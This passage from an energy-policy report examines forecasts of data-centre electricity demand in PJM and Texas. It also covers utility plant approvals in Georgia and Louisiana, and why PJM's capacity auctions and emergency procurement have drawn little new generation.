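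ERCOT discounted its utilities' figures more heavily. In 2025, when the record peak in Texas was 85.5 GW, the utilities' submissions implied a peak of about 218 GW in 2031. ERCOT assumed delays and applied the ratio of actual to requested demand that it had observed, which reduced the figure to about 145 GW, still 70% above the record.

### An independent forecast

For its 2027 forecast, PJM hired Charles River Associates to estimate data-centre demand separately from the utilities. Stover and Patria describe a method that uses a national estimate to cap the total demand in the forecast and a list of projects to predict where and when it will arrive.

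The national estimate starts with how much electricity data centres would use if nothing constrained them. This demand grows by 17% a year until 2032 and 3% a year afterwards. The consultants assume that AI adoption follows the same curve as internet adoption, only faster, and that the electricity needed to train models declines after 2032 as developers run out of public text. The training assumption is open to doubt, since developers also train models through trial and error and on data that other models produce.

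The consultants then apply the tightest of three limits: power, chips and materials. S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026) singles out two of the bottlenecks they identified. When a limit binds, the model lowers the starting point for later growth:

**Next year's demand = the lower of forecast and achievable demand this year × (1 + growth rate)**

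If developers want 100 GW but can build only 90 GW, the model applies 17% growth to the 90 GW and forecasts 105 GW for the following year, compared with 117 GW without the limit. It never adds back the missing 12 GW. The consultants argue that efficiency gains, delays and high prices would eliminate part of the postponed demand, but because of how the model is built, the limits can only lower the forecast.

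The forecasters build their list of projects by combining the utilities' submissions with commercial databases, removing duplicates, and counting buildings by the same developer within two miles of each other as one campus. They sort the projects by readiness, from speculative requests to sites with leased space or power already connected, and estimate each one's chance of completion from how earlier projects turned out. They also add unnamed projects for later years, because no developer has yet applied for a data centre that will open in 2040.

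The power limit makes the forecast harder to use for planning investment. Using PJM's 2026 forecast as a placeholder, the consultants found that supply would fall about 30 GW short of PJM's reserve requirement at the worst point in 2030–2035. When the grid can't serve a data centre, their model delays it, moves it elsewhere or gives it on-site generation. This is sensible for predicting what will happen. But if PJM removes demand from the forecast because there are too few plants, and then uses that forecast to decide how many plants to buy, the forecast will help prolong the shortage. Planners need to see both the demand that existing plans allow and the demand that would arrive if the grid could serve it.

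The consultants marked their August figures as provisional and planned to present final results on 14 October. They also prepared cases with faster construction, slower construction and weaker adoption of AI. In the weaker-adoption case, 60% of individuals use AI by 2040, compared with 95% in the base case.

### How forecasts have fared

In May 2026, PJM (2026) compared the large-load demand in its 2025 forecast with what utilities reported for that July.

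| Zone | Forecast (MW) | Observed (MW) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| AEP | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 546 | 623 | +14% |
| PSEG (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| Other zones | 169 | not shown | – |
| Total | 7,735 | 8,167 | +6% |

Across the four zones with both forecast and actual figures, data-centre demand was 8% above the forecast, and nearly all of the excess was in Dominion's zone. Boyd (2026) notes in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the forecasts may cover more than data centres, so the comparison isn't exact.

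The result is evidence against the view that data-centre demand is mostly imaginary, but we can infer little from it about demand in 2030. PJM had published the forecast only six months earlier, when the data centres that would run that summer were already built or nearly finished. Speculative and duplicate projects inflate the forecasts for later years, which PJM can't yet check.

PJM's revisions give a better sense of the uncertainty. In January 2026 it lowered its forecast of the summer peak by 2.6 GW for 2026, 4.4 GW for 2028 and 1.6 GW for 2031. Utility Dive reports that large loads accounted for about half of the 2026 cut, and a weaker economic outlook for most of the rest. According to Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom*, shares in the power company Vistra fell by as much as 3.1% the day PJM announced the cuts. Analysts at Jefferies, however,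 interpreted the cuts as delays rather than weaker demand.

PJM raised its long-run growth rate from 3.1% to 3.6% a year, which would take the summer peak to 222 GW in 2036. The rate rose partly because PJM lowered its figure for 2026. Growth to the same peak from the earlier figure would have been 3.4% a year. The forecast is still a sharp break with the past, since the region's record of 165 GW dates from 2006, according to PJM's *Planning*. PJM expects energy use to grow faster than the peak, at 5.3% a year, which would raise average demand from about 62% of the summer peak to 74%.

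Forecasts changed more for individual zones within PJM than for the region as a whole. For 2031, PJM raised its forecast for ComEd's zone in Illinois by 3.7 GW and lowered its forecast for AEP's zone by the same amount. These revisions cancel out in the total, but a planner who had approved a line into AEP's zone based on the earlier forecast could not move it to ComEd's.

Twelve utilities presented new requests on 29 September 2026, using a template that includes more detail about each project's site, permits and finances. By early November, utilities had lowered their large-load forecasts enough that PJM's planned emergency purchase of capacity could shrink from 6,800 MW to 630 MW, according to Jefferies analysts cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). PJM will publish its next forecast in January 2027.

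National forecasts have mostly risen. Wilson and colleagues at Grid Strategies found that utilities' five-year forecasts of growth in peak demand rose from 24 GW in 2022 to 166 GW in 2025. Data centres made up about 90 GW of the 166 GW, roughly 25 GW more than market analysts' estimates supported. NERC's ten-year forecast of growth in summer peak demand rose from 132 GW in its 2024 assessment to 224 GW in its 2025 assessment. NERC compiles its figures from the regions' own forecasts, so they do not independently confirm the utilities' forecasts.

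### What a wrong forecast costs

An inflated forecast can raise bills before anyone builds anything. PJM's capacity auction pays nearly every plant it selects the same price, old or new, so extra forecast demand can raise the price of all the capacity it buys. For 150 GW of capacity, each additional $10 per megawatt-day costs customers about $550 million a year. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. Forecasting errors can explain only part of the data centres' share, because many of them are real.

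In November 2026 the market monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Their proposal would protect customers from higher bills, but the data centres would still draw as much power from the grid unless they brought their own supply or switched off when the grid was short.

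If planners forecast too little demand, they can end up without enough power for all their customers. Planners in PJM try to keep shortages from cutting off customers on more than one day in ten years. *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a study that the consultancy Synapse led for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission. In the study's worst case, shortages would cut off customers on more than 13 days a year by around 2030, over 100 times the target. A utility that discovers such a shortage in 2029 can't fix it quickly, because a new gas turbine takes five to seven years to arrive.

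Flegal's argument that a line built too early costs less than one built too late therefore has some merit, but mainly for equipment that others can use. New customers may take up spare capacity on a regional line within a few years, but may not do so at a substation built for one campus. PJM's separation of firm and non-firm projects is a reasonable response, because it limits what customers pay for in the next auction while letting planners consider likely later demand for lines that take a decade to build.

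Analysts in the United States have overestimated the electricity needs of computers before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of the country's electricity and that the digital economy could use half within a decade. Researchers at Berkeley Lab soon estimated that all office and network equipment used about 3%. Telecom executives were also claiming that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, when it was roughly doubling every year. Today's forecasters have better evidence because utilities can meter the data centres already running, but their forecasts still depend on what companies say about their own plans.

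Power companies overbuilt in the same years, encouraged by high prices, newly opened markets and easy credit. They added about 237 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, most of it in the first half of the decade. Demand grew more slowly than they expected, gas prices rose, and the average efficient gas plant ran at well under half its capacity in the mid-2000s. NRG Energy and Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine did in 2005. Shareholders and lenders bore much of the loss. The plants stayed on the grid and later replaced coal when gas became cheap.

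Customers fared worse when monopoly utilities made a similar mistake. In the 1960s and early 1970s, utilities ordered nuclear reactors on the assumption that demand would keep doubling every ten years. Demand growth then slowed, construction costs rose sharply, and utilities cancelled more than 100 of the reactors. Regulators let many utilities recover part of what they had spent on the cancelled reactors from customers.

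## Building power plants under a monopoly utility

Many states began requiring utilities to plan in public before building, partly in response to the cancelled reactors. Where a monopoly utility still owns the power plants, as in much of the Southeast, it forecasts demand, proposes the plants and builds them, and a state commission checks its work. Such a utility can commit billions of dollars within months, largely because it can recover the cost from its customers.

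### From a resource plan to the rate base

The utility starts with a resource plan, which compares forecast peak demand with the capacity of the plants it expects to have. It adds a reserve margin to the peak to cover breakdowns and extreme weather. Georgia Power, the main utility in Georgia, uses a winter margin of 26%, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Stipulation* on the company's 2025 plan. The company therefore seeks about 1.26 GW of capacity for each gigawatt of data-centre demand in its winter forecast.

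Next, the utility normally invites bids. Burgess (2026), a consultant who testified for opponents of Entergy Louisiana's latest plants, explains that Louisiana's rules require an open competition among all kinds of supply, including power that other companies offer to sell. An independent monitor must oversee the bidding.

The utility then asks the commission to certify that the public needs the plant. Commission staff, consumer groups and large industrial customers question the utility in writing, file their own testimony and cross-examine its witnesses at a hearing. In Louisiana, an administrative law judge usually recommends a decision before the commissioners vote.

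Once a plant opens, its cost enters the rate base. Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), which sets out the terms for the first plants the company is building for Meta, allows it to start charging for each plant in the month after the plant begins operating. The commission reviews the construction costs later and can refuse any that were imprudent.

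| Application | Filed | Decision | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entergy Louisiana, three plants for Meta | 30 October 2024 | Approved 20 August 2025 | 2,262 MW |
| Georgia Power | 30 July 2025 | Approved 19 December 2025 | 9,885 MW |
| Entergy Louisiana, seven more plants for Meta | 25 March 2026 | Vote due 16 December 2026 | 5,278 MW |

These applications moved quickly because the utility did not have to win over lenders for each plant or wait for market prices to rise. Once one commission approved a plant, the utility could be reasonably sure of getting its money back.

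That assurance also leaves customers carrying the risk. Regulators generally judge whether a decision was prudent by what the company knew when it made it. If a data centre closes ten years later, the closure doesn't make the decision to build the plant imprudent, and customers of a monopoly can't avoid paying for the plant by switching suppliers.

### Georgia Power

Georgia Power asked for 9,885 MW, mostly to serve data centres. Energy-Storage.news' *Georgia Power agrees electric bill deal with regulators* lists more than 3,600 MW of new gas plants and more than 3,000 MW of batteries. The batteries help meet peak demand but generate no electricity, so the company could serve less steady demand than the total implies.

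Construction and equipment would cost about $20 billion, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Lame-duck Commission Sides with Georgia Power and Data Centers* (2025). The alliance, which opposed the plan, estimates that customers could pay $50–60 billion once financing, profit and other costs are included. This is plausible because customers in the earlier example of a $1 billion line repaid about $2.54 for every dollar invested, and at that rate $20 billion becomes $51 billion. But the payments would stretch over 40 years, and batteries wear out sooner.

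The commission's staff objected that Georgia Power had not signed contracts with all the data centres it expected. If those data centres never came, the new plants could become stranded assets. *Georgia’s Lame-Duck Utility Commission OKs Massive, Pricey Gas Buildout* (St. John, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the staff recommended approving only about a third of the request. Georgia Power had also lowered its forecast of data-centre demand in the weeks before the decision.

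The two sides then settled. The staff accepted the full 9,885 MW, and Georgia Power agreed to cover the shortfall from 2029 to 2031 if too few data centres signed up. The commissioners, two of whom had lost their seats in an election the month before, approved the deal 5–0. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025) promises that data centres or, if necessary, Georgia Power will pay for the plants, rather than existing customers.

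Georgia Power's rates are frozen until the end of 2028. Under the agreement, the company must arrange in its next rate case for large customers to bring in at least $556 million more a year, enough to put "downward pressure" of $8.50 a month on a typical household's bill. The bill could still rise if other costs add more than $8.50 a month to it.

The guarantee also lasts only three years. If a gas plant opened at the start of 2030 and customers paid it off evenly over 40 years, 95% of its cost would still be outstanding when the guarantee ended. The commission points out that it can alter or reverse the certification if the data centres don't sign. This option is most useful before construction starts, because someone still has to pay for a half-built plant if it is cancelled.

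In August 2026 the commission's staff approved Georgia Power's contract to supply a $20 billion OpenAI data centre near Savannah and added protections for other customers. *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) compares the site's demand to the output of three reactors at the state's Vogtle nuclear plant, which would be more than 3 GW. The contract resolves part of the staff's objection, but it also makes much of the building programme depend on one company's plans.

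Georgia Power has begun building two gas units at Plant Bowen with a combined capacity of nearly 1.5 GW, about 15% of the certified capacity (Swagath, 2026, *Georgia Power starts construction on new gas units at Plant Bowen*). None of the new gas plants is running yet. They will supply the general grid, so if data-centre demand fell short, other customers could use their electricity but would also have to pay for the plants once the guarantee expired.

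After the November 2026 election, the commission that approved the plants will have a Democratic majority for the first time in 30 years. Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power's data center gas* reports that the new majority is targeting Georgia Power's gas plans. The new commissioners will have more influence over plants that the company has yet to propose than over those already under construction.

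### Entergy Louisiana's first plants for Meta

Entergy Louisiana's first three plants for Meta have a capacity of 754 MW each. Two are in Richland Parish, near the data centre, and the third is in Killona, at the other end of the state. Entergy wanted to build them itself and skip the bidding because Meta was in a hurry.

The case still received a fairly full review. Staff and outside parties sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information, and the hearing lasted three days. Entergy settled with the staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable-energy association, but consumer groups and industrial customers remained opposed. According to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025), the commissioners took up the settlement directly and approved it 4–1.

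The settlement treats the plants as "system resources for all [Entergy Louisiana] customers", so their cost goes into the rates that all customers pay, and Meta's payments offset it. The commission certified the plants as prudent but expressly did not approve Meta's contract, even though that contract was the main reason for building them.

Meta's 15-year contract covers about half the average life of a gas turbine, according to News From The States. By May 2026 the estimated cost of the plants and associated lines had risen from $3.96 billion to $4.42 billion. If customers paid off the $4.42 billion evenly over 30 years, about $2.2 billion would still be owed after 15. The staff's consultant told commissioners that other customers might end up paying for the plants if Meta left, but he did not think it likely.

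The plants could still be useful without Meta. When Entergy applied, its resource plan already included four gas-fired plants due to open between 2041 and 2044, and the settlement requires the company to keep assessing whether Meta's plants affect the need for those four. If Meta's plants replaced some of them, Meta would have brought the investment forward by more than a decade and paid for the early years. But Louisiana would benefit only if it needs the capacity in the 2040s and ageing gas plants are still a cheap way to provide it.

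Entergy has broken ground on the two Richland Parish plants, which will have a combined capacity of about 1,500 MW, according to Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency. None of the three plants is running yet.

### Seven more plants

In March 2026 Entergy applied to build seven more plants of the same size for an expansion of Meta's site. The plants, batteries and transmission lines would together cost about $16 billion. The plants alone would cost roughly $2,450 per kilowatt. The estimate for the first three was about $1,950 per kilowatt and included some transmission lines, so the new plants would cost at least 25% more.

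Entergy is using a fast-track procedure, the Lightning Initiative, which the commission adopted in December 2025. A utility can skip the bidding if it meets these conditions:

- It has a signed contract with a new or growing customer that wants service within five years.
- It would otherwise be short of power.
- Louisiana Economic Development confirms the customer's interest.
- The contract lasts at least 15 years and includes an option to renew.
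- The customer's fixed payments cover at least half of the new capacity's fixed costs during the contract.

A utility could meet the last condition and still leave other customers exposed to half of the fixed costs. Meta's proposed contract would protect them better. For as long as it runs, its minimum monthly charges would cover all of the plants' fixed costs other than fuel and major maintenance.

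The contract would run for 20 years from 2028, but the plants would not open until 2030 and 2031. Entergy wants to spread the cost of the Richland Parish plants over 20 years and the cost of those in Pointe Coupee Parish over 32. Assuming even repayment, this is roughly what would remain when the contract ended in 2048:

| Plants | Capacity | Estimated cost | Repayment period | Unpaid in 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
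| Four in Richland Parish | 3,016 MW | $7.1 billion | 20 years | $0.7 billion |
| Three in Pointe Coupee Parish | 2,262 MW | $5.8 billion | 32 years | $2.7 billion |
| Total | 5,278 MW | $12.9 billion | – | $3.4 billion |

Arbaje (2026) reaches the same total in *Meta Hides Data Center Info*, using Entergy's estimate that the plants and batteries will be about 75% paid off by then. Arbaje works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the application. Meta could continue to pay if it renewed its contract, but if it left, other customers would take over the remaining cost, along with plants that could still be used for years.

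Entergy calculates that serving the expansion would leave its other customers about $2 billion better off in today's money if Meta renews, or $991 million if it does not. The smaller figure is only 3.5% of the $28.5 billion of costs in the calculation. Entergy used Meta's own demand projection and did not test a lower one. Opponents had obtained a subpoena for more evidence from Meta, but the commissioners cancelled it in August 2026, as Arbaje reports in a later version of the article.

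While Meta remains a customer, a modest cost overrun is less likely to wipe out the benefit than Burgess suggests, because Entergy would adjust Meta's minimum charges to reflect what the plants actually cost. However, Entergy does not expect to complete the adjustment until about 2035, and Burgess notes that the first project is already 11.7% over its original estimate. Fuel is a more persistent problem, because Entergy must pay to reserve space on gas pipelines however much the plants run, and it recovers that cost from all customers according to their electricity use. If Meta used less than planned, other customers would pay a larger share.

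The largest risk is that Meta leaves early. The contract includes a termination fee, but according to Burgess it would not cover plants that Entergy chose to keep for its other customers. Entergy would have reason to keep them because it earns a return on whatever stays in the rate base. Burgess recommends that the commission bar Entergy from charging other customers for such plants until the original 20 years are over. That would give Entergy a reason to pursue Meta, or find another large customer, before turning to households.

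Burgess also concludes that only the first of the seven plants may be urgent. He proposes approving two now and holding competitive bidding for any others the commission does not certify. Entergy replied that splitting the case would be inefficient and cause needless delay. But the plants are due to open over a 15-month period, so the commission could probably stagger its decisions without holding up the earliest plants.

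Davante Lewis, the commissioner who voted against the first three plants, objected that eight months was too short to review seven more, according to WRKF (2026). Hawkins (2026), in *Tracked changes*, reports that an Entergy executive twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions, which calls the commission's independence into question. In early December opponents asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission had adopted the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

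### Entergy's wider plan

Entergy Louisiana's parent company, which also owns utilities in Arkansas, Mississippi and Texas, plans to add 13 GW of capacity across the group by 2029. Nearly 9 GW of that is approved and under construction. The seven plants still awaiting approval in Louisiana are due after 2029.

Meta accounts for much of the growth in Entergy's plans but not all of it. Entergy Louisiana also wants to buy a power plant in Texas. According to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026), a consultant reported that the purchase could add $8 or more to the average monthly bill. Entergy (2026) replied that it was not buying the plant for any single customer, and that its 2023 resource plan had forecast shortages from 2027 without counting any demand from Meta. That forecast supports Entergy's case that it needed more supply anyway, but it also means that Entergy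 can't credit data centres with every plant it adds. Buying a plant from another owner also does less for the grid than building one.

### Keeping coal plants open

A utility can also meet new demand by delaying the retirement of an old plant. In 2022 Georgia Power proposed closing two of the four coal units at Plant Bowen by the end of 2027. The resource plan that the commission approved in July 2025 keeps all four running into the 2030s, and the company is now building gas units at the same site.

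Delaying a coal unit's closure can cost much less than building a gas plant. At the price of the new Richland Parish plants, 754 MW of gas capacity would cost about $1.8 billion to build. Customers would pay roughly $180 million in the first year, at the earlier rate of $100 million for each $1 billion. If repairs and upkeep on a coal unit of the same size cost $80 million a year, keeping it open instead would save customers about $100 million in that year, before fuel and pollution controls. The utility could also close the coal unit a few years later if the data centres never arrived, whereas customers would pay for a new gas plant for decades.

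Keeping old coal plants open longer increases pollution and the risk of breakdowns. The plants can also lose money when they run. Entergy's settlement for the first Meta plants therefore generally requires the company to run Nelson 6, a coal unit in Louisiana, only when its power is competitive in the regional market. The federal government has been less concerned with cost. Days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close in May 2025, the US energy secretary used emergency powers to keep it open.

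Delayed retirements weaken the claim that data centres are renewing the grid. If a utility builds a 1 GW gas plant for a data centre and keeps open a 1 GW coal plant that the gas plant could have replaced, it has enlarged its fleet but put off renewing it. The gas plant may eventually allow the coal plant to close, but only if the utility doesn't commit the gas plant's output to another data centre first.

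## Building power plants through markets and contracts

In Texas and much of PJM's territory, independent companies build power plants without a regulator's assurance that customers will repay the cost, so their investors bear most of the loss if demand disappears. Data centres have helped push PJM's capacity price up elevenfold over four auctions, but developers have offered very little new supply.

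### How a capacity auction should attract new plants

A plant that PJM needs only on the hottest and coldest days sells too little electricity to cover its costs. The capacity auction is meant to make up the difference.

PJM uses its forecast of peak demand to work out how much unforced capacity it needs. For the year from June 2028, it needed 0.94 MW for each megawatt of forecast peak. The ratio is below one, even with a reserve margin, because unforced capacity excludes output that PJM can't rely on. PJM then draws up a demand curve, a schedule of prices that rise as capacity gets scarcer. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and so do customers who will cut their use on request (demand response). PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays them all the same price, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains. The commitment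 lasts one year, and PJM normally holds the auction three years ahead so that developers can win a commitment before they build.

Suppose a new gas plant costs $300 a year for each kilowatt (kW) of capacity, and its owner expects to earn $200 from selling electricity, after paying for fuel. The owner needs another $100 from the auction. When the region has too many plants, the auction price falls below $100 and nobody builds. A shortage of plants pushes the price above $100, and developers should build until it comes down again.

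Capacity prices were low while PJM had plants to spare. For the year from June 2024, its reserve margin was 20.4% against a target of 17.7%, and capacity cost $28.92 per megawatt-day, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). In the next auction, held in July 2024, the price rose to $269.92.

### What the high prices brought

The next three auctions all ended at a price cap.

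| Year supplied (June to May) | Auction held | Price per MW-day | Shortfall against PJM's requirement | New or upgraded capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | none | 2,668 MW |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | 6,517 MW | 774 MW |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 | 6,831 MW | 525 MW |

In the July 2026 auction, new and upgraded plants made up 0.4% of the capacity that PJM bought. At the auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, they will earn about $62 million for the year, out of a total of $16.4 billion. Customers will pay less than that total, because some have their own plants or long contracts. Constellation, which owns the country's largest fleet of reactors, expects about $2.2 billion, mostly for nuclear plants that have run for decades. The auction pays old plants the full price to discourage their owners from closing them, but this makes each new megawatt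 very expensive to attract.

The total capacity that PJM bought rose by 3,733 MW. Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* traces most of the increase to existing plants. About 2,800 MW came from PJM raising its ratings of gas plants, partly because they had performed better in recent winters. Another 2,000 MW of gas capacity came from coal units that owners converted to gas. These conversions are investments, but they replace coal capacity that PJM already had. Some plants that had sat out the previous auction also returned.

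Demand response fell by 277 MW, even though it should be the quickest resource to expand because it needs no power plant. PJM accepted all the demand response on offer, so the shortfall arose because too few customers offered it.

### What a new gas plant has to earn

A price of $325 per megawatt-day is about $119 per kilowatt per year. PJM pays this only for unforced capacity, and it counts its benchmark plant at about 79% of maximum output, so the owner receives about $94 a year for each kilowatt built.

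A new combined-cycle gas plant, the efficient type that runs for much of the year, costs about $3,000 per kW, according to BNP Paribas analysts cited by Power Magazine. An owner who repaid that sum evenly over 20 years at 7.5% interest would need $294 per kW each year, before taxes and upkeep. The table shows what the plant would have to earn from selling electricity if it ran 60% of the time.

| Capacity price | Capacity income per kW built | Still needed per kW | Needed per MWh, above fuel cost |
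|---|---|---|---|
| $325 per MW-day | $94 | $200 | $38 |
| $555 per MW-day | $160 | $134 | $26 |

BNP's note gives forward prices in PJM of $66–68 per MWh for 2027–2029. If fuel cost $30 per MWh, the plant would earn about $37 per MWh above its fuel cost, so at those prices it would come close to paying for itself even with a capacity price of $325. But a plant ordered today would open after the period those prices cover. Private investors also usually want a higher return than a regulated utility does. At a 10% return, the plant would need $352 per kW a year, or $49 per MWh above fuel cost at the $325 capacity price.

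This helps explain why the BNP analyst Moses Sutton doubted that even $555 alone would get new combined-cycle plants built. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need "significantly more" than $325.

### Why developers didn't build more

PJM held the July 2026 auction 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years, which left developers little time to build new plants. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), an inquiry into the first shortfall, found that the time needed to develop a new plant had grown from 24 months to 44. Delivery times for turbines and large transformers alone had grown from 18 months to between three and four years. The notice was short because a complaint filed in 2016 led FERC to make PJM delay its auctions. In a statement published by FERC, a commissioner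 says PJM has been in "a constant state of triage" since then, running one auction after another to catch up.

Low prices are also part of the reason some plants were not built. According to PJM, a project that could open by June 2027 had probably applied for a grid connection between 2015 and 2021. Capacity prices fell from $140 for the year beginning June 2021 to $29 for the year beginning June 2024, so developers with a place in the queue had little reason to go ahead.

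But slow construction can't be the whole explanation. Hardly any developers committed to a gas plant as soon as prices jumped in July 2024, though one that already had a connection agreement could have opened a plant in about March 2028, in time for the delivery year covered by the latest auction.

Plenty of projects had permission to connect. PJM reports that projects totalling about 57 GW have signed connection agreements or been offered one. Since 2020, developers have cancelled agreements for about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. Permitting accounted for 29% of the changes developers made to their construction milestones between 2023 and 2025. PJM runs the connection queue, so it has an interest in showing that the bottleneck lies elsewhere. Some projects may also have lost their sites or lenders during years in the queue. Even so, the cancelled agreements show that a faster queue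 would not have been enough.

PJM now expects to process new applications in one to two years. In June 2026, FERC approved a fast track for up to ten projects a year for two years. Each project must supply at least 250 MW and be able to open within three years, according to *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* (Howland, 2026). Twenty projects of the minimum size would add 5 GW before PJM discounted their output.

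Even a developer with a permit, a turbine and a grid connection would have a guaranteed capacity price for only one year, while the plant takes 20 years to pay off. Lenders give little weight to one high auction price because they have seen the price fall by four-fifths within three auctions. PJM now accepts that a one-year price commitment is incompatible with securing enough supply, according to a May 2026 PJM report that regulators cite in State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026).

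### The argument over the price cap

Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to FERC about PJM's rising capacity prices in December 2024. A settlement the following month led to a price cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175. FERC approved these limits for two auctions and extended them to two more in April 2026. It found that PJM could still signal its need for new plants while protecting customers from higher prices.

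When PJM reran the July 2026 auction without the cap, the price rose to $554.72 across most of the region and to $776.69 in northern Illinois, where transmission limits restricted imports. The total bill rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM secured only 77 MW more. Even if it had accepted every offer, it would have fallen about 5.5 GW short.

The simulation is good evidence that customers would have gained almost nothing that year by paying more. It is weaker evidence about investment, because PJM used the offers companies made with the cap in place and acknowledges that they might have offered differently without the cap.

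Critics of the cap also point to the previous auction, when companies offered 810 MW at prices above it. PJM's inquiry suggests that some of these companies could have earned more by selling to neighbouring regions, while others had development costs that the cap did not cover. Accepting all 810 MW would have closed about an eighth of the shortfall.

A more serious objection is that the cap could deter investment in new plants. It applies to delivery years up to May 2030. A gas plant started in December 2026 and built in 44 months would open in August 2030, so the cap wouldn't affect its revenue. But the developer would still have to consider whether politicians would impose another cap the next time prices rose. Hoos warns of an "intervention doom loop", in which measures to hold down prices deter investors and the resulting shortages prompt more intervention. Nobody can test that from auction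 results, but the fear is reasonable, since governors obtained an extension of a cap that was originally to last for two auctions.

Trade associations disagree about whether the market attracts new power plants. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, argues that it rewards existing plants but fails to attract new ones. Exelon, the parent of the main utility in northern Illinois, wants the law to let utilities build their own plants, which would return part of PJM to the system used in Georgia and Louisiana. The Electric Power Supply Association, whose members would compete with those plants, replies that developers have proposed "tens of gigawatts" of projects since prices jumped and that permits and grid connections are holding them up. In PJM's latest application round, developers submitted 811 projects totalling about 220 GW, although an application commits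 them to much less than a construction contract would.

### PJM's emergency purchase

On 15 January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states jointly urged PJM to hold an emergency auction by September. The auction would offer new plants up to 15 years of guaranteed revenue and charge the cost to data centres that had not brought their own power supply. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction* (2026) set a goal of more than $15 billion of new plants. PJM's rules already provided for an emergency auction, but only after three consecutive auctions with large shortfalls. On 16 January its board decided to start the process without waiting for those shortfalls.

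PJM's first proposal, in April, aimed to buy about 15 GW, based on expected needs in the summer of 2029. By May it had reduced the target to the shortfall for 2028/29, according to Aurora Energy Research (2026). In a July vote, PJM's members preferred a plan from a group of utilities and data-centre companies that relied on willing buyers, but the board largely kept PJM's own design and filed it with FERC at the end of the month.

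Under the purchase plan in PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), each developer would name the price it needs for its capacity and, if selected, receive that price rather than a common one. PJM would accept projects with the earliest opening dates first, then the cheapest, and keep the average price at or below $555 per megawatt-day.

The winners must also offer their capacity in the ordinary auctions. If a plant's agreed price is $500 and the auction price is $325, customers pay the owner the $175 difference. If the auction price rises to $600, the owner pays customers $100. This removes most of the price risk that worries lenders, though the owner still bears the risk that PJM will lower the plant's capacity rating.

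The 15-year commitments run from June 2028 to May 2043, regardless of when a plant opens. New plants can qualify with an opening date as late as June 2032, but one that opened then would receive only 11 years of guaranteed revenue. It would also open four years after the shortage that justified the purchase.

The penalty for failing to build is small, too. A project that promises 500 MW of unforced capacity at $500 per megawatt-day would owe 20% of a year's expected capacity revenue, or about $18 million, for each year of delay. PJM would cancel the commitment after three years, so the project would owe at most about $55 million, or 3% of the $1.9 billion cost of building a gas plant of that size. A developer whose costs had risen sharply might prefer to pay the penalty and abandon the project.

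PJM planned to take offers from 30 September. On 29 September FERC accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months. *FERC Practice* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026) reports that FERC wanted to examine further how PJM would divide the cost, what collateral the companies that supply customers would post, and what would happen if a transmission owner left PJM. In its order, FERC encouraged PJM to file a new version instead of waiting for the hearing. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

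PJM filed its amendments on 29 October. Under the new timetable in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), developers would submit offers from 1 to 28 March 2027, and PJM would set the final target on 28 April and publish the results on 10 May. The amended plan would assign costs to areas according to the growth of their large loads.

The purchase may be very small. PJM will recalculate the shortfall and subtract new supply already under contract. Jefferies analysts cited by Howland say the target could be as little as 630 MW with the utilities' lower forecasts of large loads. At the 79% rating, providing 630 MW of unforced capacity would take about 800 MW of gas capacity, equivalent to a single large plant. It would cost roughly $2.4 billion, less than a sixth of the investment the White House and governors called for.

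A smaller target would spare customers from underwriting plants for data centres that never open. But it would also size the purchase to one year's needs, although the plants would run for decades. If developers have only postponed their data centres, as Jefferies concluded when PJM lowered its forecast in January, that demand will arrive after the purchase has closed.

PJM is also trying to match data-centre companies with suppliers so that they can sign contracts directly. It invited both sides to take part in June 2026, and expected the process to last six to nine months. Developers had earlier expressed interest in supplying more than 130 GW under such contracts, but this did not commit them to supply it. A signed contract would give a plant the same long-term revenue as the emergency purchase, without making other customers party to the deal. FERC rejected PJM's related plan to curtail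 data centres without their own supply, so data-centre companies have less reason to sign.

### Texas without a capacity auction

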